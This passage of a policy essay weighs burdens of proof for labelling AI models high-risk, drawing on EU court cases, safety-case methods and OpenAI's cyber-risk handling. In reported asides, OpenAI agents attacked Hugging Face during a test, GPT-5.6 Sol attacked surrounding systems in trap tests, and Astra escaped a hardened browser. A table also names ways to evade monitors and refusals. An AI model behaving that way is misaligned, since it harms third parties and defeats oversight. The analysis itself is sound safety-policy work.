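This standard is hard to place on the ladder from "reason to suspect" to "beyond reasonable doubt" because it sets both how strong the evidence must be and what it must show. ByteDance had to make a strong case that the presumption was open to question, but it did not have to prove that TikTok was not a gatekeeper until the investigation.

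ByteDance's arguments failed mostly because its data could be explained in other ways. It reported that about 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram, and 77% also used Facebook, as a sign that TikTok did not lock them in. The judges replied that users of every large social network also use others, and that Instagram and Facebook already had most of these people before TikTok arrived in 2018. ByteDance also claimed that it had no "ecosystem", a family of connected services that makes leaving harder, but it never described its services or how they fitted together, which the judges thought it was best placed to do.

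The court also found that the Commission had erred in law when it dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant on the ground that the company's market value already met the alternative test. Low turnover can support a company's case in combination with other arguments. But it cannot rebut the presumption alone, and ByteDance's other arguments had failed, so the error could not have changed the result. The Commission had also treated the ecosystem argument as if it concerned only advertising, although ByteDance had raised other advantages. That did not change the result either, because TikTok had grown to half the size of Facebook without an ecosystem like Meta's.

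A third problem was procedural. The Commission stated in its decision that ByteDance did have an ecosystem without first putting this to the company, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a lawyer's report on the later appeal hearing. The judges again upheld the decision on its remaining grounds. At the appeal hearing, ByteDance complained that the Commission had taken five new facts from online articles and blogs.

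In the General Court's view, an error matters only if it could have had a decisive effect on the outcome. This makes a designation based on thresholds hard to overturn. When the thresholds are undisputed, the Commission already has sufficient grounds to designate, so a flaw in its answer to one argument matters only if that argument might have succeeded.

Companies sometimes avoid designation. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without an investigation, and declined to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service after investigating them. Microsoft had supplied figures showing that Bing accounted for 3.6% of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge was ten times smaller than Chrome. ByteDance included no comparable figures in its notification.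 In court it offered a new calculation that gave TikTok between 5% and 10% of the combined users of nine platforms, but the judges refused to consider it because companies must submit rebuttal evidence with the notification.

A developer with a general-purpose model could copy Microsoft's approach. Since the AI Act measures a model against the most advanced ones, test results far below the leaders' might persuade the Commission, as Bing's tiny share did. A developer whose model scores about half as well as the leaders' would be closer to ByteDance's position.

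### The appeal, and what carries over to AI

ByteDance appealed, and the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, heard the case on 12 May 2026 (The Next Web, *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status*, 2026). On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the court, recommended that it rule against ByteDance. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, a ruling is expected in the coming months, and the judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases.

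Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and said a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", according to Thibault Schrepel's *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026). The act provides that the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company meets the standard. In companies' favor, Biondi read this as requiring the Commission to open one. His opinion covers only part of the appeal, because the court asked him to address only some of ByteDance's arguments.

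The AI Act's version of the procedure is harsher on the company. A model developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and assemble its arguments, compared with two months for a platform. Article 52 also provides for no market investigation, so the developer has no later stage at which to develop a promising but incomplete argument.

Article 52 omits the word "manifestly", on which the General Court partly relied, so a developer could argue for a lower standard. The Commission could answer that Article 52 keeps "exceptionally", and that a developer which must "demonstrate" the absence of risk has, if anything, more to prove than ByteDance did. The Commission seems more likely to win, because the AI Act's legislators copied most of the older clause and would have had little reason to do so if they had wanted designation to be easy to avoid.

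Companies still go to court over designations that are hard to contest. ByteDance's case has lasted about three years, but TikTok has had to follow the gatekeeper rules in the meantime because the General Court refused in February 2024 to suspend the designation. Meta won a case over Facebook Marketplace in June 2026, but by then the Commission had already withdrawn that service's gatekeeper status, as Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reported.

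### When the company cannot count: *Zalando*

A size threshold is only as reliable as the count behind it, and the company usually does the counting. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers. Only the sales by those other sellers make it an "online platform" under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* describes the company's argument that customers who buy only from Zalando itself should not be counted as platform users.

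Zalando put the relevant number of users at about 30 million, while the Commission counted all users, more than 83 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) reports that the Commission won. Zalando could not tell which users had seen outside sellers' offers, so the Commission was entitled to treat all of them as having done so, as the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* explains.

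The court did not need to decide how many people had seen outside sellers' offers, because the gap in Zalando's records counted against Zalando. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, which is very important when the regulator has none. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would let the Commission count all the compute in a series of training runs if the developer could not show which runs contributed to the final model. No court has extended the reasoning this far, and a judge might think it unfair to a small developer that rents its chips and keeps limited logs.

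Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the law applies unevenly without a common method of counting users. The complaint has some merit, because a company that can separate its users may stay below the threshold while an otherwise identical company that cannot exceeds it. The Commission's guidelines on compute reduce this problem for AI, although developers can still choose between estimation methods.

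### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

In September 2025 the research institute Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its initial training on a large body of text. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests. If a model can be better with less training compute, then compute does not reliably rank models by ability, let alone by danger.

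Supporters can reply that a threshold only has to sort models into two groups, so the order within each group does not matter. This reply works when both models are well above the threshold, but it fails when the threshold falls between them, because the weaker model then gets the label and the stronger one does not.

Gains in training efficiency make the problem worse over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. In three years, a developer could match a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today with 5 × 10^24, which is half the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate the new model on its own initiative, but it would need evidence about the model's abilities or reach, and the threshold was supposed to avoid that case-by-case work. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than for making a final judgement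 on them.

Lists and numbers also go out of date, and updating them requires a judgment about where the danger lies. The Commission can amend the compute threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. If the danger comes from a model being more capable than its rivals, the threshold should rise as the leading models grow, but if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. The AI Act's comparison with the leading models favours raising the threshold, even though some of the harms that worry its supporters come from fixed abilities.

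Schrepel, a critic of the Digital Markets Act, objects to the way such rules shift the burden of proof. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the *Bytedance* judgment itself. Ordinary competition law puts the burden on the authority and lets companies bring new evidence to court, whereas a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act must prove its own case, to a high standard, in one filing. The General Court answered that the Act is a separate regime meant to designate companies quickly. That is a fair answer because a designation does not accuse the company of breaking any law, but it becomes less convincing as the duties attached to designation grow heavier.

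Developers also still supply the facts on which the rules depend, although some facts are easier to misrepresent than others. A developer can rewrite the description of a hiring tool's purpose in an afternoon. Training compute is harder to misreport because other people hold records of it, such as chip orders, cloud invoices and electricity bills, and a developer hiding a large training run would have to keep its account consistent with all of them. It could more easily stay below the threshold legally, by training a small model on the outputs of a large one or by stopping a run just short of the threshold. If it does cross the threshold and doesn't report it, the Commission can designate the model only once it "becomes aware" of it, and Article 52 leaves open how it would find out.

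## The case for requiring evidence of harm first

A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations takes on extra duties in the EU even if nobody has shown that the model can hurt anyone. Some researchers, investors and politicians think strict duties should instead require evidence of past harm or of a measured increase in risk over the tools people already have. A regulator could still act before a disaster under this standard, but would need more than a plausible account of how one might happen.

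*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against requiring evidence of harm first, but quotes many people who favor it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to keep to existing rules until "we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most of what people can, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

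Casado's condition would hold back any new AI regime. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, asks for a high standard of evidence only where lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy". This version is easier to defend because it allows light rules when evidence is thin.

Premature designation can also reduce competition. Suppose complying with the high-risk duties costs €200,000 for any hiring tool (an invented figure). That is 20% of annual revenue for a company with sales of €1 million and 0.02% for one with sales of €1 billion. The small company may give up, leaving the large one with one fewer rival. This argument is weaker for general-purpose models, since few small companies can afford to train one above the threshold.

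### Ebers on the evidence behind the AI Act

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, makes the most detailed legal version of the complaint in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports risk-based regulation but doesn't think the AI Act is an example of it. He thinks the Act's list of high-risk uses regulates typical cases instead of actual risks, so it covers harmless tools and makes their developers argue for an exception.

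Ebers also found little evidence behind the list. The European Commission relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and did not study AI in use. The Council and the European Parliament then added more uses with little or no justification. He called the categories "the result of a political compromise at a particular point in time". He gave a similar account of the computing threshold, saying France and Germany had lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

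Ebers's other main complaint is that the AI Act considers risks but not benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. That could justify using an opaque program that diagnoses patients more accurately than a transparent one, but Ebers found it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same reasoning.

CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, supported Ebers's paper, although he states that the views are his own. His best evidence comes from the Commission, so it does not depend on his independence. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission conceded that "robust and representative evidence for harms inflicted by the use of AI is scarce", but it blamed the scarcity on a lack of data and of any means of monitoring AI. If nobody was monitoring AI, the lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that little harm occurred.

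### The marginal-risk test

Holders of this view need a way to measure risk before harm occurs. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed one for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) so that anyone can run and modify them. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what society already faces. The method has six steps, applied here to a general-purpose model that might help intruders attack hospital networks:

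1. **Name the threat.** The analyst specifies who would attack and how. A criminal gang that encrypts patient records for ransom needs different help from a foreign intelligence service.
2. **Measure the existing risk.** Gangs already attack hospitals with tools that scan for software flaws, so the analyst estimates how often they succeed without the model.
3. **List the existing defences.** Hospitals have backups, software updates and network monitoring, which may stop an attack whether or not AI helped to plan it.
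4. **Find evidence of what the model adds.** The analyst compares attackers who have the model with similar attackers who have only the older tools.
5. **Judge how easily defenders could respond.** Hospitals might use the same model to find and repair their own flaws first.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** An estimate may depend, for instance, on hospitals actually installing the repairs.

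The fourth step decides most cases, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing. If $A$ is the number of attempts a year, $s$ the share that succeed and $h$ the average harm from a success, the added risk is

$$\Delta R = A_1 s_1 h_1 - A_0 s_0 h_0,$$

where 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. Suppose 100 attempts a year succeed 5% of the time without the model, which makes five successful attacks. With the model, less skilled criminals join in, so there are 300 attempts, of which 4% succeed. The success rate has fallen, yet there are now twelve successful attacks. A laboratory test that measured only the success rate would have made the model look harmless.

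Small tests also leave a lot of doubt. Imagine that testers with the model break into 14 of 20 practice networks, and equally skilled testers without it break into 11 of another 20. The gap is 15 percentage points. Chance alone would typically move it by about as much, since its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{20}+\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{20}}\approx 0.15.$$

A regulator could reasonably conclude that the model more likely than not helps attackers, but could hardly call the evidence clear and convincing. The testers would need about 80 networks in each group for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors, a common rule of thumb for ruling out chance. Such trials are feasible, as researchers have already run one on AI help in a biology laboratory, but they need funding.

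Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They found that open models added considerable risk in the case of sexual images of real people made without consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them, and victims had already come forward. The method can therefore support strict rules as well as oppose them.

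Kapoor and colleagues reached their finding on software flaws in early 2024, assuming that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Models are much better now, so a regulator would have to run the comparison again. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, and that their method cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of.

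### The choice of baseline

The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The paper warns that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, each increase looks small, but eight releases more than double the risk, since $1.1^8 \approx 2.14$.

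Competition makes this worse. If five companies release equally capable models in the same month, each can claim that it added no risk because the other four models were available anyway. The AI Act avoids this by designating any model that matches the most advanced ones. A regulator using the marginal-risk test could also avoid it by fixing the baseline at a date before any such model existed, but developers would then answer for risks that their rivals had already created.

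*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open model more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter treatment for one well below them. It also concedes that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against existing tools.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical rates and case studies of harm without AI language models, then estimates how much the models add. This works for hacking, which has a long record. Some dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no such baseline.

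### The Benzene decision

American law on workplace safety offers a model of what a regulator should have to prove. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not found that 10 parts per million caused leukaemia. It presumed that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proves otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

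In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit. Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, held that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" that a new limit could reduce, because "safe" does not mean risk-free. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene. Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

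He also put the burden of proof on the agency, which had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure presented a significant risk. The agency did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty". It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it could require monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit to check whether it had set the limit too high.

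OSHA lost because it had not made the finding, and the risk itself may have been large enough. An industry witness estimated that exposure at existing levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that upper estimate comes to

$$\frac{2}{30{,}000}\times\frac{45}{6}=\frac{1}{2{,}000},$$

which is much closer to one in a thousand than to one in a billion. OSHA rejected the estimate and put no figure of its own in its place. In 1987, after assessing the risk, it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again. Supporters of evidence first can say that the requirement did not stop the agency from acting. Their critics can point out that workers waited nine years for the same limit.

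The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Four of the nine justices agreed on the significant-risk requirement, and only three of them joined the passage on the burden of proof. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit on the different ground that Congress had given the agency too much power with too little guidance. Justice Marshall, writing for four dissenters, accused Stevens's group of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute.

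*Benzene* also supports only part of what Ebers wants. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits. *Benzene* limited an agency whose statute left the burden of proof on it, and Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes put that burden on industry instead. The decision is therefore a weak argument against a threshold that legislators themselves wrote into law, as in the AI Act or California's SB 53.

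### The reply: a high bar can keep the evidence from appearing

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Kapoor, Narayanan and Casper all contributed to the report, so people on both sides of the argument accept that the problem is real. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, recommending particular policies was outside the report's scope.

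Casper and colleagues argue that the dilemma is partly self-inflicted, because a high bar for evidence delays the rules that would produce the evidence. Companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for or taken money from the companies whose products they study. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people behind *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies.

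A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failure on every launch would still complete nine in a row about 5% of the time, since $0.72^9 \approx 0.05$. Nine successes therefore could not rule out a high failure rate, and a few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence about rare disasters.

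Their solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register a model or write down its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to hurry with process rules. They propose 15 measures, and some would affect designation much more than others:

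| Measure | What a regulator would learn | Could it change a designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models | That a model exists, even if its developer has not released it | Yes, if the developer had failed to notify |
| Records of computing use | Whether training crossed a threshold | Yes, under laws that use one |
| Independent risk assessments | What the model can do and, if assessors also test older tools, what it adds | Yes, in either direction |
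| Monitoring and incident reports | What harm occurred in use | Yes, but only after release |
| Whistleblower protection | Results that the developer kept to itself | Yes, if someone comes forward |
| Records of security measures and shutdown procedures | How well the developer controls the model | Seldom, if the law classifies by capability |

Independent assessments would matter most because they could provide the comparison that the marginal-risk test needs. Records of computing use would only help a regulator apply a threshold that critics such as Ebers reject.

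In February 2025, Casper and colleagues credited the EU with fully adopting nine of the 15 measures and the United States with one. But several of the EU measures, including incident reports for general-purpose models, apply only once a system has the label. If the regulator needs evidence of harm before applying the label, it may never get the reports that would provide that evidence.

### How supporters of evidence first can answer

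Casper and colleagues answer the objection that their measures would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding ones. This is a good answer for those companies, but not for a small company selling a hiring tool, which has made no such promises and has no safety team. Process rules can also keep a product off the market as effectively as a ban, since a high-risk hiring tool cannot be sold before its conformity assessment.

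Another objection is that information gathered under process rules will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Supporters of requiring evidence of harm first have little reason to object to that, since they think regulation should come about this way.

Supporters of requiring evidence of harm first can also accept much of the proposal without giving up their position. Bommasani et al. themselves called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, though they did not specify what regulators should do. Stevens's suggestion of monitoring below the exposure limit has the same structure, with strict duties where the evidence supports them and record-keeping below that point. Lawmakers could require every seller of a hiring tool to record results by age group for a year, then designate as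 high-risk the tools that treat older applicants worse than human recruiters do. The harm is frequent enough to appear in the records, although some applicants would be unfairly rejected while the data were being collected.

The same plan would be reckless for the general-purpose model if the first clear entry in the records were a successful attack on a hospital. In this case supporters have to rely on abilities measured before release and choose between two readings of their own standard. If they insist on data from past harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor did for AGI, a regulator can never designate a model because of an unprecedented danger. If they accept cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support, as Stevens did, a regulator could designate the model on test results and expert judgement, though people would still dispute which experts and tests to trust.

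## The case for acting on credible risk and making the developer disprove it

In *Benzene*, Justice Stevens let OSHA make cautious assumptions but left it with the burden of proof. Supporters of a precautionary rule would lower the standard further where harm could be severe and irreversible, and would shift the burden to the developer. A regulator could designate a general-purpose model as high-risk on a credible indication of danger, and the designation would stay unless the developer showed that the model was safe enough.

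The main reason for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it knows the most about its system. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures, tests and governance for outsiders to verify their safety claims. If the regulator has to prove danger, a developer benefits from testing little and keeping few records. If the developer has to prove safety, every gap in its records counts against it, as the gap in Zalando's did. The developer also collects the revenue from a risky model, while most of the people who would suffer from an attack on a hospital never agreed to the risk. Wrongly designating a model is also easier to reverse than failing to designate a dangerous one, because a regulator can lift a designation but cannot undo patient deaths from a hospital outage.

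A legislature could accept the low standard and still leave the burden of proof on the regulator. The two best-known court rulings on precaution support only the low standard, not shifting the burden to the developer.

### What courts have required of precaution

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it let engines run more efficiently. By the early 1970s cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that enough lead poisons people, but nobody could say how much harm came from petrol, since people also absorb lead from food and some children swallow flakes of old paint. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

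Lead manufacturers and refiners argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm caused by petrol lead alone. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the EPA's order aside in 1974, with one judge dissenting. The full court reheard the case and upheld the order by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it. The EPA therefore needed to find only a "significant risk of harm", and it could act before any harm occurred. Wright also treated danger as a product of probability and severity, so a smaller chance is enough when the harm is graver.

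His answer about the other sources of lead also applies to AI. Even people who breathed almost no airborne lead had 10 to 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, and symptoms could appear at 50 to 60. A small addition from traffic therefore mattered most to a city child already near the top of the normal range. A general-purpose model likewise adds to the attacks hospitals already suffer, and the same extra help for intruders does more damage at a hospital that can barely fend them off now.

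Part of *Ethyl* is out of date. The judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statute and asked only whether its finding had a rational basis in the evidence. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But Wright thought the plain meaning of "endanger" led to the same result, and ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) records that the court also considered Congress's deletion of a requirement for factual findings. In 1977 Congress rewrote the clause to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, which settled the point in the EPA's favour.

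The leading European case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned it from feed, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass to people and make related medicines ineffective, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), and the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected all of its claims, according to a case summary by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002).

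According to *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, the judges did not require "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real, but they ruled out a "purely hypothetical approach" based on conjecture. The authorities had to assess how probable and how serious the harm was before relying on precaution. The Council could depart from its scientific committee's advice only if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality, which the judges thought it had done.

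Under *Pfizer*, a regulator could not designate a general-purpose model as high-risk merely because a model that writes good code might one day shut down a hospital. The regulator could probably do so if the model had broken into most of a set of practice networks built like a hospital's and criminals could easily access it, even if nobody had yet used it to attack a hospital.

In both cases the public authority still had to gather evidence of the risk. Laws that put the burden on the company usually do so through a licence. Under EU pesticide law, for instance, industry should demonstrate that its products do not harm human health before anyone may sell them. Article 52 of the AI Act places a similar burden on the developer of a model above the compute threshold. A precautionary rule for AI could combine the two approaches by requiring the regulator to show a credible risk and the developer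 then to rebut it. This would work like the presumption in *Bytedance*, except that evidence of danger, rather than size, would trigger it.

### How a safety case discharges the burden

Engineers' standard way of meeting such a burden is the safety case, which has to show only that a system is safe enough for its use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that AI developers borrow it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Britain began to require safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, meaning that it can withstand attempts to refute it.

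A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. The developer breaks it into smaller claims, explains why together they support the large one, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, facts that would make a step fail even if the evidence for it is accurate. The developer has to answer each defeater with better evidence or a narrower claim.

In another paper of 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Suppose a developer claims that its general-purpose model will not materially raise the chance of an attack that shuts down a hospital in the six months after release. Its case might look like this:

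| Smaller claim | Developer's evidence | A reviewer's attempt to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out such an attack | It broke into 2 of 20 practice networks | Repeat the test with more time and better tools |
| The model will not help criminals | It refuses 91.5% of requests designed to trick it | Try many different tricks for the same request |
| The company would notice an attack and stop it | Its monitors caught 48 of 50 staged attacks | Split one attack among several accounts |
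| Nobody can steal the model | Hired intruders failed to copy it in a month | Have the intruders impersonate an employee |

The refusal rate is a real one, which OpenAI reported for its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the other figures are invented. A rate of 91.5% looks high, but an attacker can try again. If ten tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be

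$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59.$$

Ten versions of one trick would tend to fail together, so the true figure may be lower. On the other hand, a criminal who finds a trick that works can keep using it. The second claim therefore fails as it stands, and the developer needs evidence that its other safeguards would catch what the model does not refuse. (OpenAI does run separate programs that screen requests, and it gave only a small group of testers early access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.)

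Setting out the steps also shows which of them matter most. If the model really cannot carry out the attack, the other three claims hardly matter. If it can, refusals and monitoring back each other up, since a paying customer must get past both. Security against theft has no backup, because a thief could remove the refusals and run the model where nobody monitors it. Suppose reviewers put the chance of failure at 10% for refusals, 10% for monitoring and 5% for security against theft. If these failures are independent, the chance that the safeguards fail altogether is

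$$1-(1-0.1\times 0.1)(1-0.05)\approx 0.06,$$

and nearly all of it comes from theft. A developer that spent another year improving refusals would barely change the result.

Only the evidence in the first row of the table is likely to help a developer rebut the AI Act's systemic-risk label, because that label depends on capabilities. The evidence in the other rows becomes useful later, when the developer has to show that it manages the risk.

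### OpenAI's rule for its own training runs

The strongest recent support for safety cases comes from a developer, OpenAI. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI is less firm about full safety cases, which it describes as an ideal to build towards, and it admits that nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

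*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes how OpenAI's guidelines test the case for a training run. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. The training team thus bears the burden of proof, since one unconvinced leader can stop the run, but all the reviewers work for OpenAI.

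The guidelines also leave out the decision regulators care about most. They cover reinforcement learning but not the use or release of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI went further in November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among its new processes, described a safety review before each stage from research to public release, and acknowledged that the requirements slow releases down.

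That month OpenAI also agreed to let outsiders examine some of its claims. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the testing organisation Apollo Research will assess four of them: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that hard testing does not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough for Apollo to refute, unlike a general assurance that a model is safe.

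### Developers who "cannot rule out" danger

Developers already apply a low standard of proof to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, without establishing that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for its user, as "High" in biology on its own scale of dangerous abilities, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. By December it was planning as though its new models could reach the "High" level, Coulton (2025) reported in a Bloomberg item on the company's cybersecurity work.

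OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra illustrates this standard. A model reaches OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described its evidence as preliminary, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

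Firmer evidence came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In assessments run by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after the low standard had put stricter controls in place. A low standard is bound to produce some false alarms, though, and one correct warning is not enough to tell how often.

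Read literally, "cannot rule out" is a looser standard than *Pfizer*, because it would also cover risks that are only conjecture. OpenAI had test results, so its concern was more than conjecture. The phrase mainly sets the burden of proof, so that a model gets the stricter treatment if the evidence leaves the company undecided.

Supporters of precaution can fairly ask why a regulator should need more proof than the companies do. But the comparison is limited, because OpenAI wrote the thresholds, can rewrite them, and judges its own evidence. Announcing that a model may be critically dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. And a law that imposed heavy duties on developers who say they "cannot rule out" a danger would give them a reason to stop saying so. Legislators could reduce that problem by basing the duties on the underlying test results instead of the company's conclusion.

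### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Nobody can prove that something will never happen, so a burden to disprove all risk would be impossible to meet. A safety case has a more modest aim, because "safe enough" allows for some risk and engineers can often put a number on it. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about

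$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later built traps based on that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A clean record over 100 such tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%, which is high for a company that runs thousands of agents. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean tests, which would be expensive but possible.

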